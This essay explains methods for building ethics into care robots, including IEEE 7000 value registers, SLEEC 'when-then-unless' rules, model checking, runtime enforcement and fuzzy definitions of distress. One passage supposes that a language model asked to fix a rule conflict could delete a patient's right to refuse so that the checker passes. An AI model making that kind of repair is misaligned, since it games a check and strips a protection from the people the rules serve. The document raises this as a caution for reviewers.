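Other requirements came from the literature. One is that the robot should work equally well with male and female voices, different accents and different skin colours. No participant had mentioned that the robot might misjudge the position of a black patient's leg. Another is that the robot should look functional and not very human, so that it does not deceive patients. But the nurses had suggested giving it a name and making it look less industrial, so that it would not scare patients. Satisfying both will require a compromise.

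The team used BS 8611 to assign each requirement a method of checking. It also copied the ethical risks and requirements into the project's main engineering documents, where engineers would see them in their ordinary work. Some requirements still need numbers. "Equally well" becomes testable only when someone decides, for instance, that the average error in locating a leg may differ by no more than one centimetre between groups of patients.

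Nielsen and colleagues found that BS 8611 gave them a useful procedure that went beyond listing risks, but few concrete methods for carrying out each step. For example, they had to work out for themselves how to involve users. They also note that a process starting with what to avoid is less suited to finding out what good a robot could do.

### The IEEE 7000 process

IEEE 7000 gives more detailed instructions and covers benefits as well as harms. Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the group that wrote it, writes in Technology and Society that the work took five years and that 154 experts were involved at some point. The IEEE approved the standard in June 2021. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international bodies ISO and IEC then adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 through a fast-track procedure.

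The method that implements the standard is called *value-based engineering*. The fullest explanations are insider accounts by Spiekermann, who wrote the standard's first draft, and her doctoral student Till Winkler. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain the process in its published form. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), they worked through an earlier version with a start-up that planned to offer medical consultations by video.

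The team first writes a *concept of operations*, a description of what the system will do, where, and with whose data. For a robot that turns patients, this would include where the camera images go and whether the arm's manufacturer can log in remotely. If a supplier refuses access to its part of the system, the team may have to find another supplier or build that part itself.

The next step is to identify the stakeholders. The patient and the nurse deal with the robot directly. Others are affected without using it, such as the patient in the next bed or the colleague who used to help turn the patient. A *Value Lead*, who needs to know moral philosophy and understand engineering, guides the discussions with stakeholders, but the managers and developers remain responsible for ethics.

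The Value Lead puts three questions to the stakeholders and the project team, each based on a moral theory:

- What good and bad consequences would follow if many people used the system? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which affected values do you think so important that society should preserve them? (duty ethics)

When answering the second question for the nursing robot, the team might note that nurses could lose the habit of talking to a patient while turning her. The team can add a fourth question from the ethical tradition of the place where the system will operate. At the video-consultation start-up, the business plan contained 12 values. Answering the questions identified 467 possible effects on values, 253 positive and 214 negative.

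The 467 effects are too many to design for separately, so the Value Lead groups them into *core values*, such as privacy, each with several *value qualities*, such as control over one's own health data. At the start-up, the grouping took several days and produced 14 core values. The team then checks each core value against the law and the philosophical literature, because stakeholders rarely think of everything that a value such as privacy involves.

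Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. Under the standard's criteria, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, the organisation must not use people merely as a means, and its leaders must be able to accept responsibility for the ranking. At the start-up, the researchers recommended putting knowledge first, which would have meant a platform where doctors advise each other on difficult cases. The chief executive preferred equality, which called for a help desk that refers any patient to a good specialist. The help desk would store much less patient data than the platform.

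The team turns each value quality into one or more *ethical value requirements*, with a measurable threshold where possible. Some requirements concern the organisation instead of the machine. For instance, the start-up's promise of equality depended on finding specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price.

In risk-based design, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement. For each realistic *threat*, the team adds a *control*, a feature or procedure that counters it. If a failure could injure someone or break the law, the team also assesses the possible damage and chooses stricter controls to match.

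Throughout the project, the team keeps a *Value Register*, which uses a numbering system to link every control back to a requirement, a value quality and a core value. The register should also show who took part and who signed off the decisions. An auditor can use it to find out why a camera has a shutter, or to check whether the engineers acted on a value such as privacy.

### Tracing privacy to an acceptance test

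Suppose the nursing robot uses a camera to find the patient's shoulders and hips. She may be partly undressed. One chain in an invented Value Register could look like this:

| Number | Level | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Core value | Privacy |
| 2.1 | Value quality | Only the staff caring for the patient see her undressed |
| 2.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | No camera image leaves the robot, and none remains on it 10 seconds after the arm stops |
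| 2.1.1.1 | Threat | An emergency stop interrupts the program before it deletes the images |
| 2.1.1.1.1 | Control | A separate timer clears the images after every stop, whatever the cause |

The figure of 10 seconds is a judgement. Nielsen and colleagues conclude from data protection law that the robot should collect only necessary data and delete it immediately after use, but an engineer has to decide what "immediately" means. The register should give the reason for the choice so that a patient representative can dispute it.

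For the acceptance test, the robot could turn a dummy 300 times while testers press the emergency stop during each turn. They would record all network traffic and search the robot's memory and storage 10 seconds after each stop. The robot would fail if even one image was found or transmitted.

Passing all 300 runs would not prove that the robot never keeps an image. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the testers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one emergency stop in 100 leaves an image behind. To support a stronger claim, they would need many more runs or a formal check of the software.

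The robot could also pass and still make the patient feel watched. The hospital would have to ask patients, who might want a shutter they can see closing. The nurses' worry about their employer calls for an organisational requirement, such as a written agreement that managers will not use the robot's data to judge staff. An auditor can check the agreement and the list of people with access to the data.

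### Value sensitive design and its care-centred version

IEEE 7000 draws heavily on *value sensitive design*, an approach that researchers have developed since the 1990s and applied in more than 200 case studies. Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation, which the team repeats as the design develops. For a robot that lifts patients, the engineer would work out what dignity means when someone is lifted (conceptual), watch and interview patients and nurses (empirical), and examine how features such as the gripper support or undermine dignity (technical). This approach gives the engineer much more freedom than IEEE 7000 does. Spiekermann and Winkler consider that freedom a weakness, because companies get no clear sequence of steps to follow and may be unable to trace a feature back to a value.

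Value sensitive design also does not specify which values should guide the work. For care robots, Aimee van Wynsberghe's *care-centred value sensitive design* uses four values from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. The engineer studies how people provide care before the robot arrives, and then how the robot would change that care. According to *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, the aim is for care values to come into existence through the robot's use.

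For lifting, this means the engineer would look at everything a nurse does during the lift. The nurse may feel the patient tense up, ask whether it hurts and look for sore skin. A robot that lifts safely on its own could therefore make the care worse. The engineer might decide that the robot should carry the weight while the nurse keeps her hands on the patient. IEEE 7000 could lead to the same design, but only if somebody raised these values during elicitation.

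The care-centred method goes straight from describing a robot to evaluating it, without covering the engineering in between. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a master's-level engineering thesis from Delft, Landuyt (2026) tried the method at a Dutch robotics company that was developing a robot to move through care corridors. An engineer there said it offered little guidance for everyday development. The company's engineers and the care staff also meant different things by the same words. To an engineer, for example, attentiveness meant a sensor that raises an alarm when a patient leaves the bed, while care staff used the word for noticing a need from someone's posture and expression.

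Landuyt added a hierarchy that leads from a value to a norm and then to a technical requirement. For example, the value of responsiveness led to the norm that people should be able to read the robot's motion, and then to the requirement for a route planner that shows early which side the robot will pass on. Landuyt also chose measures for the robot's behaviour, such as how often it came within 0.45 metres of a person and how abruptly its acceleration changed. The new planner needed far more computation than the standard one because it had to compare 250 possible paths every 0.05 seconds.

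Landuyt found that someone had hard-coded weights of 11 for politeness and 2 for speed in the code the new planner was based on. Landuyt concludes that politeness counted 5.5 times as much as speed. That is only right if the program measures both on comparable scales, which the weights alone do not show. Either way, the source code contained an ethical choice that no nurse would have seen.

### Costs and results in use

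Most published uses of IEEE 7000 concern software. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes applying the standard to business software with an AI assistant for a large private education provider. The consultancy reports that holding workshops and involving the client's works council revealed risks early and built trust, and that the client valued the chance to discuss its worries openly. The account doesn't give the project's cost, the hours it took or any measurements of the finished system. In October 2024, the City of Vienna announced that it would use the method to improve its web portal for citizens.

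Other cases give some idea of the effort. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann's team that the method would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, and that he would definitely use it again. At the video-consultation start-up, managers had already chosen a business purpose and were reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore advise starting as early as possible and warn that applying the method to an existing product can require heavy investment.

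They also report that IEEE 7000 detects ten times as many potential harms to values as ordinary development. The figure comes from their own case studies, and finding a potential harm is easier than preventing it. A robotics company would learn more from a trial in which two teams designed the same robot, only one of them using IEEE 7000, and patients and nurses then used both versions.

### Objections to starting from values

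Different people would draw up different lists of values, so any one list can look arbitrary. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) tried to reduce this problem for the HRI Value Compass, a web tool for designers of social robots. They based its list on a literature review and had two focus groups of technology ethics experts validate it, though a patient might still want to add a value.

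Spiekermann and Winkler prefer not to start with a list of values, because it can steer a team's thinking. They describe students who analysed a system for tracking elderly customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, and found that getting help quickly mattered most. The visit alone could explain this difference, which makes the example less convincing.

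Without a list, the result also depends on whom the team happens to ask. PfleKoRo's participants mentioned neither skin colour nor the environment. It seems best to talk to people first and consult a list afterwards. Value-based engineering does roughly this when it checks stakeholders' answers against law and philosophy. IEEE 7000 has an annex of typical ethical values.

Ranking values can hide a conflict between them instead of resolving it. Suppose a hospital ranks safety above privacy, and a robot that has deleted its images breaks a patient's arm. The images might have shown how it happened, but the ranking does not settle whether the robot should have kept them, or for how long. Spiekermann and Winkler place respect above efficiency, drawing on the philosopher Max Scheler's view that values have a natural order. This is little help when safety and privacy conflict, and even efficiency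 can matter a great deal on a ward where patients wait hours to be turned.

It is better to look for a design that eases the conflict, as value sensitive design recommends. The robot could log its arm's position and force, which would show how hard it pushed without showing the patient's body. If no such design exists, the Value Register should at least record who made the choice and why.

A team can also follow the whole process and build a robot that meets its requirements but doesn't suit the place where it will work. In Landuyt's study, smooth motion was one measure of good care, and the new planner produced smoother motion than the standard one. Yet when 20 stakeholders compared the two, those from hospitals mostly preferred the standard planner, while those from care homes favoured the smoother, more yielding one.

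Advocates of value-based engineering reply that the process continues after launch, when the team monitors the effects and revises its requirements. A hospital could measure how long it takes to turn patients with and without the nursing robot, to see whether the robot saves nurses work. After some months, it could also check whether patients who could still help to turn themselves have lost that ability. If they have, the team would need to add a requirement that the robot let patients do what they can, and test the robot again.

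## Writing rules of behaviour that can be checked and enforced

Some requirements always apply, such as the ban on any camera image leaving the nursing robot, but many others have exceptions. A care robot should call for help when its user falls, though perhaps not if she is sitting up and says she is fine. It should still call if the kitchen is also on fire. If nobody writes these exceptions down, a programmer will end up deciding them alone.

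*SLEEC rules*, which a group at the University of York introduced in 2022, are a way to write down how a robot should behave. They draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, which give them their name. Each rule has the form "when X then Y unless Z". A nurse or a lawyer can read such a rule, and software can check it against other rules, compare it with the robot's design and enforce it while the robot is running.

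### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) begins with principles such as dignity, autonomy and the prevention of harm. A robot cannot act on "respect autonomy", so the paper uses a *proxy*, something more concrete that stands in for the principle. For example, asking for a person's assent can be a proxy for respecting her autonomy. The paper then links the proxy to something the robot can do, in this case recognising speech well enough to tell whether she said yes.

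A proxy always leaves out part of the principle it stands for. For example, someone who is frightened of the robot may say yes to everything, and her agreement then does not protect her autonomy. One principle can also need many rules. To protect dignity in adult care, Townsend and colleagues suggest that a robot should call a person "Professor" or "Rabbi" if she prefers it, keep her medical details confidential, let her make her own tea, and help her put on religious clothing.

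The team next looks for situations in which a simple first rule would go wrong. In the best-known example, a nursing-home robot starts with the rule "when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them". Somebody points out that the user may be undressed, so the team adds an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Somebody else points out that the user may also be highly distressed, so the team adds an exception to the exception, under which the robot opens the curtains after all. An "unless" clause like these is called a *defeater* because it cancels or replaces the normal response.

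Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, turned this pattern into a small computer language. It has the following parts:

- An *event* happens at a particular moment, like a smoke alarm going off or the robot calling for help.
- A *measure* is a piece of information the robot can look up whenever it needs it, such as whether someone is nearby.
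- The *trigger* of a rule is an event, sometimes with a condition on the measures.
- The *response* is an event that must happen or must not happen.
- "Within" sets a time limit. For a prohibition it gives the duration, since the robot would otherwise lose the use of that action for good.
- "Otherwise" gives a fallback in case the robot misses the time limit.
- "Unless" introduces a defeater, with or without a replacement response.

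One example is a firefighting drone that films a burning warehouse. When its camera starts and a person is nearby, the drone must sound an alarm within two seconds. If it doesn't, it must fly home. The alarm warns bystanders that the drone is recording them, and flying home is the fallback if the loudspeaker is broken. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped to design the language in which these rules are written. They preferred "unless" to a programmer's "if-then-else" because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

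### Three rules for a home-care robot

ALMI is a prototype robot with an arm, built to help someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It assists with cooking pasta and calls for help in an emergency. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses ALMI to explain a five-stage process. A development team lists what the robot can do, writes the rules, checks the rules for faults, builds the robot to follow them, and verifies the design. If the team gets stuck, it returns to an earlier stage or cancels the robot.

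At stage 1, the designers list the capabilities that raise ethical questions as well as those the robot needs to behave well. For example, a camera that can detect a fall can also film visitors, and a robot that can tell its user is ill should be able to get help. Thinking about principles led the researchers to add capabilities that the robot did not need for cooking pasta, such as checking whether the user is busy before announcing a meal and whether a user who has fallen agrees to a call.

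Stage 2 produces the rules. Calinescu and colleagues give three as a sample.

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied: remind her later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

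R3 balances preventing harm against respecting autonomy, using assent as a proxy for autonomy. Each rule looks sensible on its own, and a committee could easily approve all three.

### A fall, a fire and an unconscious user

At stage 3, the team looks for faults in the rules. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help. R3 forbids the robot to call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute *s*, R2 requires a call by minute *s* + 2. The robot can obey both rules only if this deadline comes after the prohibition ends, so *s* + 2 > 4, or *s* > 2. If the alarm goes off in the first two minutes, the robot has to break one of the rules.

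Calinescu and colleagues say the prohibition lasts four minutes in their table of rules, but three in their explanation of the clash. If it lasted three minutes, the robot would be unable to obey both rules only if an alarm went off in the first minute. They resolve the clash by cutting the prohibition to one minute.

| Smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by | With the 4-minute prohibition | With the 1-minute prohibition |
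|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minute 2 | Impossible | Call between minutes 1 and 2 |
| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | Impossible | Call between minutes 1 and 3 |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Call between minutes 4 and 5 | Call between minutes 3 and 5 |

Any prohibition shorter than two minutes would remove the conflict, but this fix is worse for the user because her refusal now counts for only 60 seconds. After that, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so an ambulance could be on its way while she is getting up by herself. Giving the smoke alarm priority over her refusal would have kept the full four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority in their description of the robot's control software, but not in any of the written rules.

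The other fault is worse. R3 is meant to respect people's choices, but it treats an unconscious person, who cannot assent, as if she had refused. The robot must wait four minutes before it may call for help, and even then no rule requires it to call.

The repaired rule, R3′, applies the prohibition only if the person is responsive and does not assent. If she is unresponsive, the robot must call within four minutes. The team must then return to stage 1, because the robot now needs to be able to tell whether she is responsive. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to detect a reply.

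R3′ still has a gap. Someone who has had a stroke may groan when the robot speaks to her but be unable to say yes. She is responsive and has not assented, so the robot must wait a minute before calling, and even then it is not required to call. A better rule would distinguish a clear refusal from the absence of a clear answer.

### Finding faults with software

A careful reader can find these problems by hand in a set of three rules, but a realistic set has dozens of rules written by different people. Two kinds of software check rule sets for four kinds of fault.

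| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, no robot could obey all the rules | R2 and R3 after a fall and a fire |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would allow no new behaviour | A rule to call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm, alongside R2 |
| Insufficiency | A robot can obey every rule and still do something unacceptable | The robot postpones lunch until evening, since R1 sets no limit on "later" |
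| Over-restrictiveness | The rules exclude something the robot must be able to do | Calling promptly for an unconscious person |

One kind of software checks pairs of rules for conflicts that arise over time. It translates each rule into *tock-CSP*, a mathematical notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it allows. An event called a "tock" marks each unit of time. A *model checker*, a program that searches all possible runs of a model for violations of a stated property, then runs the two rules together. In one run of R2 and R3, with a tock of one minute, the user falls and does not assent, the smoke alarm sounds, and two tocks pass. R2 now requires a call before the next tock, but R3 forbids it. Nothing can happen next, so the model checker reports a conflict and prints the sequence of events that led to it. SLEEC-TK, a free toolkit, automates these steps.

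Comparing rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose one rule requires the robot to call within two minutes of a fire, another forbids calling before it has asked the user, and a third forbids waking her to ask. The robot can follow any two of these rules, but not all three when she is asleep.

The other kind of software examines all the rules together. It turns them into logical formulas and uses a *satisfiability checker* to determine whether any sequence of events could make them all true. To look for insufficiency, the team describes something the robot must never do, such as leaving a fallen person without help for ten minutes. If the checker finds a sequence that includes this and obeys every rule, the rules are insufficient. To look for over-restrictiveness, the team describes something the robot must be able to do. The rules are too restrictive if no sequence includes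 it without breaking one of them. ALMI's rules failed this test because the checker found no sequence in which the robot called for help when the user was unconscious.

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, tried a tool of this second kind with eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor, a philosopher and a psychologist. The group wrote 233 rules for several systems, and the tool found 40 problems, about one for every six rules. So experts write faulty rules often enough to make checking worthwhile, though the experiment did not measure how many of these problems they would have noticed without the tool.

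The participants had trouble reading the results. In one ALMI conflict, the tool displayed 15 measures at each moment, although only three mattered. Kolyakov and colleagues revised it to show only those three. Four people resolved problems faster with the new version, partly because it also autocompleted what they typed.

In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) gave the model checker's output to a large language model, which explained each conflict in English and suggested two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules. Each group repaired two rules without the language model and all four with it, one group in twelve and a half minutes and the other in the full 25. Each group used the language model on its first task, so practice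 does not explain the improvement.

But the study measured only speed and the number of attempts. A language model could remove the clash between R2 and R3 by deleting the user's right to refuse, and the model checker would accept the result. So someone who understands the rule's purpose still has to review the repair.

### Building the robot and verifying its design

At stage 4, engineers connect each term in the rules to something the robot can check. "A person is on the floor" becomes the output of a fall detector, and assent becomes the outcome of a short conversation. If the robot learns from data, they include labelled examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour, such as falls where the person did or did not assent. They also add *guardrails*, separate software that monitors the robot's decisions and blocks any that break a rule. Because the guardrails are separate, the team can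 change a rule without retraining the whole robot.

Mistakes can enter here even when the rules are right. Calinescu and colleagues write that the guardrail for R3′ prevents a call unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies, but they leave out the test of responsiveness. A programmer who worked from that sentence instead of the rule would again prevent the robot from calling when the user is unconscious and cannot assent.

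Stage 5 is verification. The engineers describe the robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram notation that shows a robot's states, events and deadlines. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP so that the model checker, which has already checked the rules against each other, can check the design against those rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because it supports both kinds of check.

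For ALMI, Calinescu and colleagues invent a design in which the engineers have accidentally given priority to finishing the current task. The model checker finds this sequence of events, where each tock is one minute:

| Minutes after the fall is detected | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Carries on fetching ingredients for the meal |
| 3 | Abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | Establishes that the user assents, and calls for help |

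R3 allows four minutes, so the design fails. The exception does not apply because the user assented. The engineers can also see that if the robot had dropped the ingredients immediately, the remaining two minutes would have been well within the limit. A test team might never have staged a fall at that point in a recipe, but a model checker covers every order of events that the model allows.

However, the result is only as reliable as the model. The clock in R3 starts when the robot detects a person on the floor, which may be some time after the fall. If the robot is in another room and takes 20 minutes to find her, it can call 23 minutes after the fall and still comply. Existing tools can generate program code from a verified RoboChart diagram, which reduces the risk that the finished software differs from the design, but they don't make the fall detector more accurate.

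### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

A robot can also store its rules and apply them as situations arise. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called SLEEC@run.time. The paper's example is a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre to exercise and keep to a diet.

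The team wrote nine rules. Under one, when a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why she has to wait. If her glucose is low, it instead gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. Under another, when someone requests a patient's medical data, the robot shares it if the patient has consented and the person asking is authorised. Otherwise, it refuses and explains why.

The enforcement software sits beside the robot's ordinary control software and works in a loop:

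1. A *monitor* turns sensor readings into the conditions that appear in the rules. A temperature of 26 °C or more becomes "the room is too warm".
2. An *enforcer* works out which rules apply and what they require. It runs a formal model of the rules, which the team has checked in advance for contradictions such as having to open and close the same door.
3. An *executor* translates the requirement into tasks and passes them to the robot's own planner, which puts them ahead of whatever it had planned.

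An auditor can read nine rules more easily than the robot's whole program and can consult the enforcer's log. The team can replace the rules while the robot is working, so it is important to record which version was in force at any given time.

The researchers interviewed four experts to check that the rules were sensible, and the interviews improved them. For example, a patient may want the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm for exercise, so the robot now asks permission to leave it open. But all four experts were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods, and the researchers did not interview any nurses or patients with diabetes.

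De Sanctis and colleagues then ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the software selected the correct response in every one. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is too short a delay for a patient to notice.

They also measured how the delay grows, using artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses (basic rules and their exceptions). Evaluation time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled it. Sets of around 300 clauses took about 0.3 seconds, and an artificial set about the size of a published 39-rule set for a car took 15 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for a care robot.

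Perception is a more likely source of failure. In the 750 tests, the researchers simulated what the robot perceived, so the software received "the patient is distressed" or "the patient has physical problems" as a fact and only had to apply the rules. The perfect score shows that the software executes its rules correctly, but not that a robot can tell a tired patient from an injured one. The researchers also demonstrated one of the rules on a real humanoid robot, ARI, but that prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce a rule like R2, which depends on one.

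### Two readings of "unless"

The exercise rule that De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated on the ARI robot has three exceptions. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she has done too few repetitions, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen what she would like to do. If the exercises cause her physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

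If a patient completes all her repetitions and then hurts her knee, the robot shows her the next exercise, although most people would expect it to alert the nurse.

The reason lies in how the software interprets a chain of exceptions. De Sanctis and colleagues follow Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, who translated SLEEC rules into classical logic. Let *C*₀ be the trigger, *C*₁ and *C*₂ the conditions of two exceptions, and *O*₀, *O*₁ and *O*₂ the responses. Then the rule means:

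- If *C*₀ is true and *C*₁ is false, do *O*₀.
- If *C*₀ and *C*₁ are true and *C*₂ is false, do *O*₁.
- If all three are true, do *O*₂.

An exception therefore counts only if every earlier exception also holds. This works well for the curtains, because the user's distress matters only if she is undressed. In the language from York, as Calinescu and colleagues define it, the outermost exception that holds decides the response, whether or not the earlier ones hold. The two readings treat an injured patient differently:

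| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Chained reading | York reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Show the next exercise | Alert the nurse |
| Yes | No | Encourage her | Alert the nurse |
| Yes | Yes | Alert the nurse | Alert the nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot would not summon a nurse every time a patient lost motivation. They add that the robot's ordinary control software, not the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe physical problems. This division is reasonable if someone writes that software, but a nurse who read only the rule would think the robot could already handle such problems.

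The 750 tests could not have revealed this problem, because the researchers used the chained reading to work out the expected answers. A test in which the robot urges on an injured patient would count as a success. It would help to show stakeholders the rule next to a table of every combination of conditions, which has only eight rows for three exceptions.

### Putting a number on "distressed"

The curtain rule also uses words with no sharp boundary. For example, it is unclear whether someone in a nightgown counts as dressed, or how upset someone must be to count as "highly distressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

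To define "dressed", the user gives each type of clothing a score. In one example, tops score 0.4, trousers and skirts 0.5, sleepwear 0.8 and a dress 1, and the user counts as dressed at a total of 0.8 or more. A nightgown is therefore enough, as is a shirt with trousers, which scores 0.9. In another example, one sock and a hat score 0.23, which is too low to count as dressed.

The published algorithm adds each distinct score only once, so that a second pair of socks does not make the user count as more dressed. But if a user gave 0.5 to tops and 0.5 to trousers, the algorithm would add only one of those scores and count the user as undressed while wearing both. Numerical definitions therefore need testing as much as any other software does.

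For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. A reading can belong partly to two categories, so a heart rate might be mostly "medium" and slightly "high". There are 81 combinations of three age groups with low, medium or high values for the three readings. A table assigns each combination *i* a distress level *Dᵢ*, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The weight *wᵢ* expresses how well the person fits that combination, and equals the weakest of the four matches. The overall score is the weighted average:

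*D\** = Σ *Dᵢwᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the score is 0.635. They set the threshold at 0.6, so the robot concludes that the user is highly distressed and opens the curtains although she is undressed.

The outcome in this example depends heavily on the threshold. If only medium and high combinations contributed, a score of 0.635 would mean that 55% of the weight was on medium distress. A threshold of 0.65, halfway between the two levels, would have kept the curtains closed. Like the weight for politeness in Landuyt's study, the threshold is an ethical choice, though its numerical form makes that easy to miss. Assadi and Inverardi justify 0.6 by the shape of the overlapping regions in their diagram, which has little to do with how a distressed person feels about having her curtains opened.

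The readings are also doubtful evidence. Fever or exercise can raise someone's heart rate, and a person in despair can have a normal pulse. Assadi and Inverardi report no trial with people to show how often the score is right.

Fuzzy logic has one clear advantage over leaving "distressed" undefined, because an auditor can inspect and dispute the numbers. But this rule may have a simpler solution. The user has already asked for the curtains to be open, so the robot could tell her that she is undressed and ask whether she still wants them open. It would then not need to measure her distress.

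### Missing rules

Checking software can search only for problems someone has described. For example, it will not report the case of a stroke patient who groans but cannot answer unless a team member has thought of it. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that a robot with incomplete rules may behave unacceptably. Their enforcer cannot detect such behaviour, because it evaluates only the conditions in its rules.

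Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they call for a formal criterion for deciding when a set is good enough. No such criterion exists yet, but an ethical risk assessment is a practical substitute. The team can describe each hazard listed in the assessment as unacceptable behaviour and have the satisfiability checker look for it. An auditor could then see which hazards the rules address, although the result would still depend on the quality of the list.

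Other approaches rely less on foreseeing each situation. A robot can predict the outcomes of its possible actions and compare them, and developers of large AI models give the models broader rules in ordinary language. Both approaches are less precise than SLEEC rules, which makes them harder to check.

### When stakeholders disagree

A conflict between rules often comes from a conflict between values. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) link each value to a goal, each goal to tasks, and each task to SLEEC rules that a tool generates. When the checker finds a conflict, the team can trace it back to the underlying values, much as they could with a Value Register.

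They demonstrate the method on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. Suppose the system has just started to track the patient outdoors when she restricts her consent to partial monitoring. One rule requires the system to get the tracking under way within 300 seconds, and another forbids the tracking because she has restricted her consent. The tool reports that the system is stuck, and people have to decide what it should do.

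Silva Junior and colleagues suggest separating "hard" ethics, such as safety constraints, from "soft" ethics, such as privacy and autonomy. The team may trade soft values against each other but may not give up the hard ones. The distinction is not entirely clear, because they class autonomy as soft, yet their own specification of the patient's consent lists data protection law as one of its sources. A team that treated her consent as negotiable could be breaking the law.

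Some disagreements do not affect the robot's behaviour. The experts whom De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed differed over whether refusing to share data without consent serves autonomy or merely obeys the law. The researchers changed the label, and the robot behaved as before. Disagreement over the length of the prohibition in R3 does affect what the robot does. A geriatrician who has seen patients lie on the floor for hours may want no prohibition, while a user who dreads another trip to hospital may want a long one.

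Townsend and colleagues think that involving stakeholders makes the resulting rules more legitimate but may not settle such disputes. They warn that discussion may expose deeper disagreement than anyone expected, and that people may have to live with some moral conflicts. Calinescu and colleagues add that a team that cannot agree may have to cancel the robot. They consider this a good outcome if the alternative is a robot that violates people's norms, though a company that has already paid for the prototype may disagree.

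The York language allows constants whose values the team fills in when it installs the robot, including values that reflect the user's preferences. If the length of R3's prohibition were one of these constants, each user could choose how long the robot must respect her refusal. The rule checker would limit her choice to less than two minutes, unless the team also changed what happens in a fire.

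## Building a robot that predicts the harm its actions may cause

A SLEEC rule usually takes effect after an event, such as a smoke alarm sounding or the user falling. To prevent the fall, a robot has to predict where the user is heading and what difference its own actions would make. It can do this with a *consequence engine*, a component that simulates each action open to the robot and filters the actions by their predicted harm.

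Its best-known predecessor, the *ethical governor* that Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons, relies mainly on rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains that the governor intercepts every proposal to use lethal force and vetoes any that breaks the law of war or the rules of engagement. If a proposal passes, the governor looks for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position that would do the least collateral damage while still hitting the target. Arkin's team assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately, and supplied that information in advance in its case studies.

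Vetoing a robot's actions does little to protect someone who is walking towards a hole, because a robot that stands still breaks no prohibition. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) set out to build a robot that would move into the person's path to block them.

### Scoring four actions by hand

The engine contains an *internal model*, which is a simulation of the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby. It works in a loop:

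1. A tracking system supplies the current position and heading of the robot and the people around it.
2. The engine simulates one possible action of the robot, together with what the people would do in the meantime.
3. An evaluator scores the danger of the outcome for each of them. In the example that Winfield and colleagues give, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole.
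4. The engine repeats this for every other action.
5. A separate piece of logic compares the scores and passes the acceptable actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which chooses among them.

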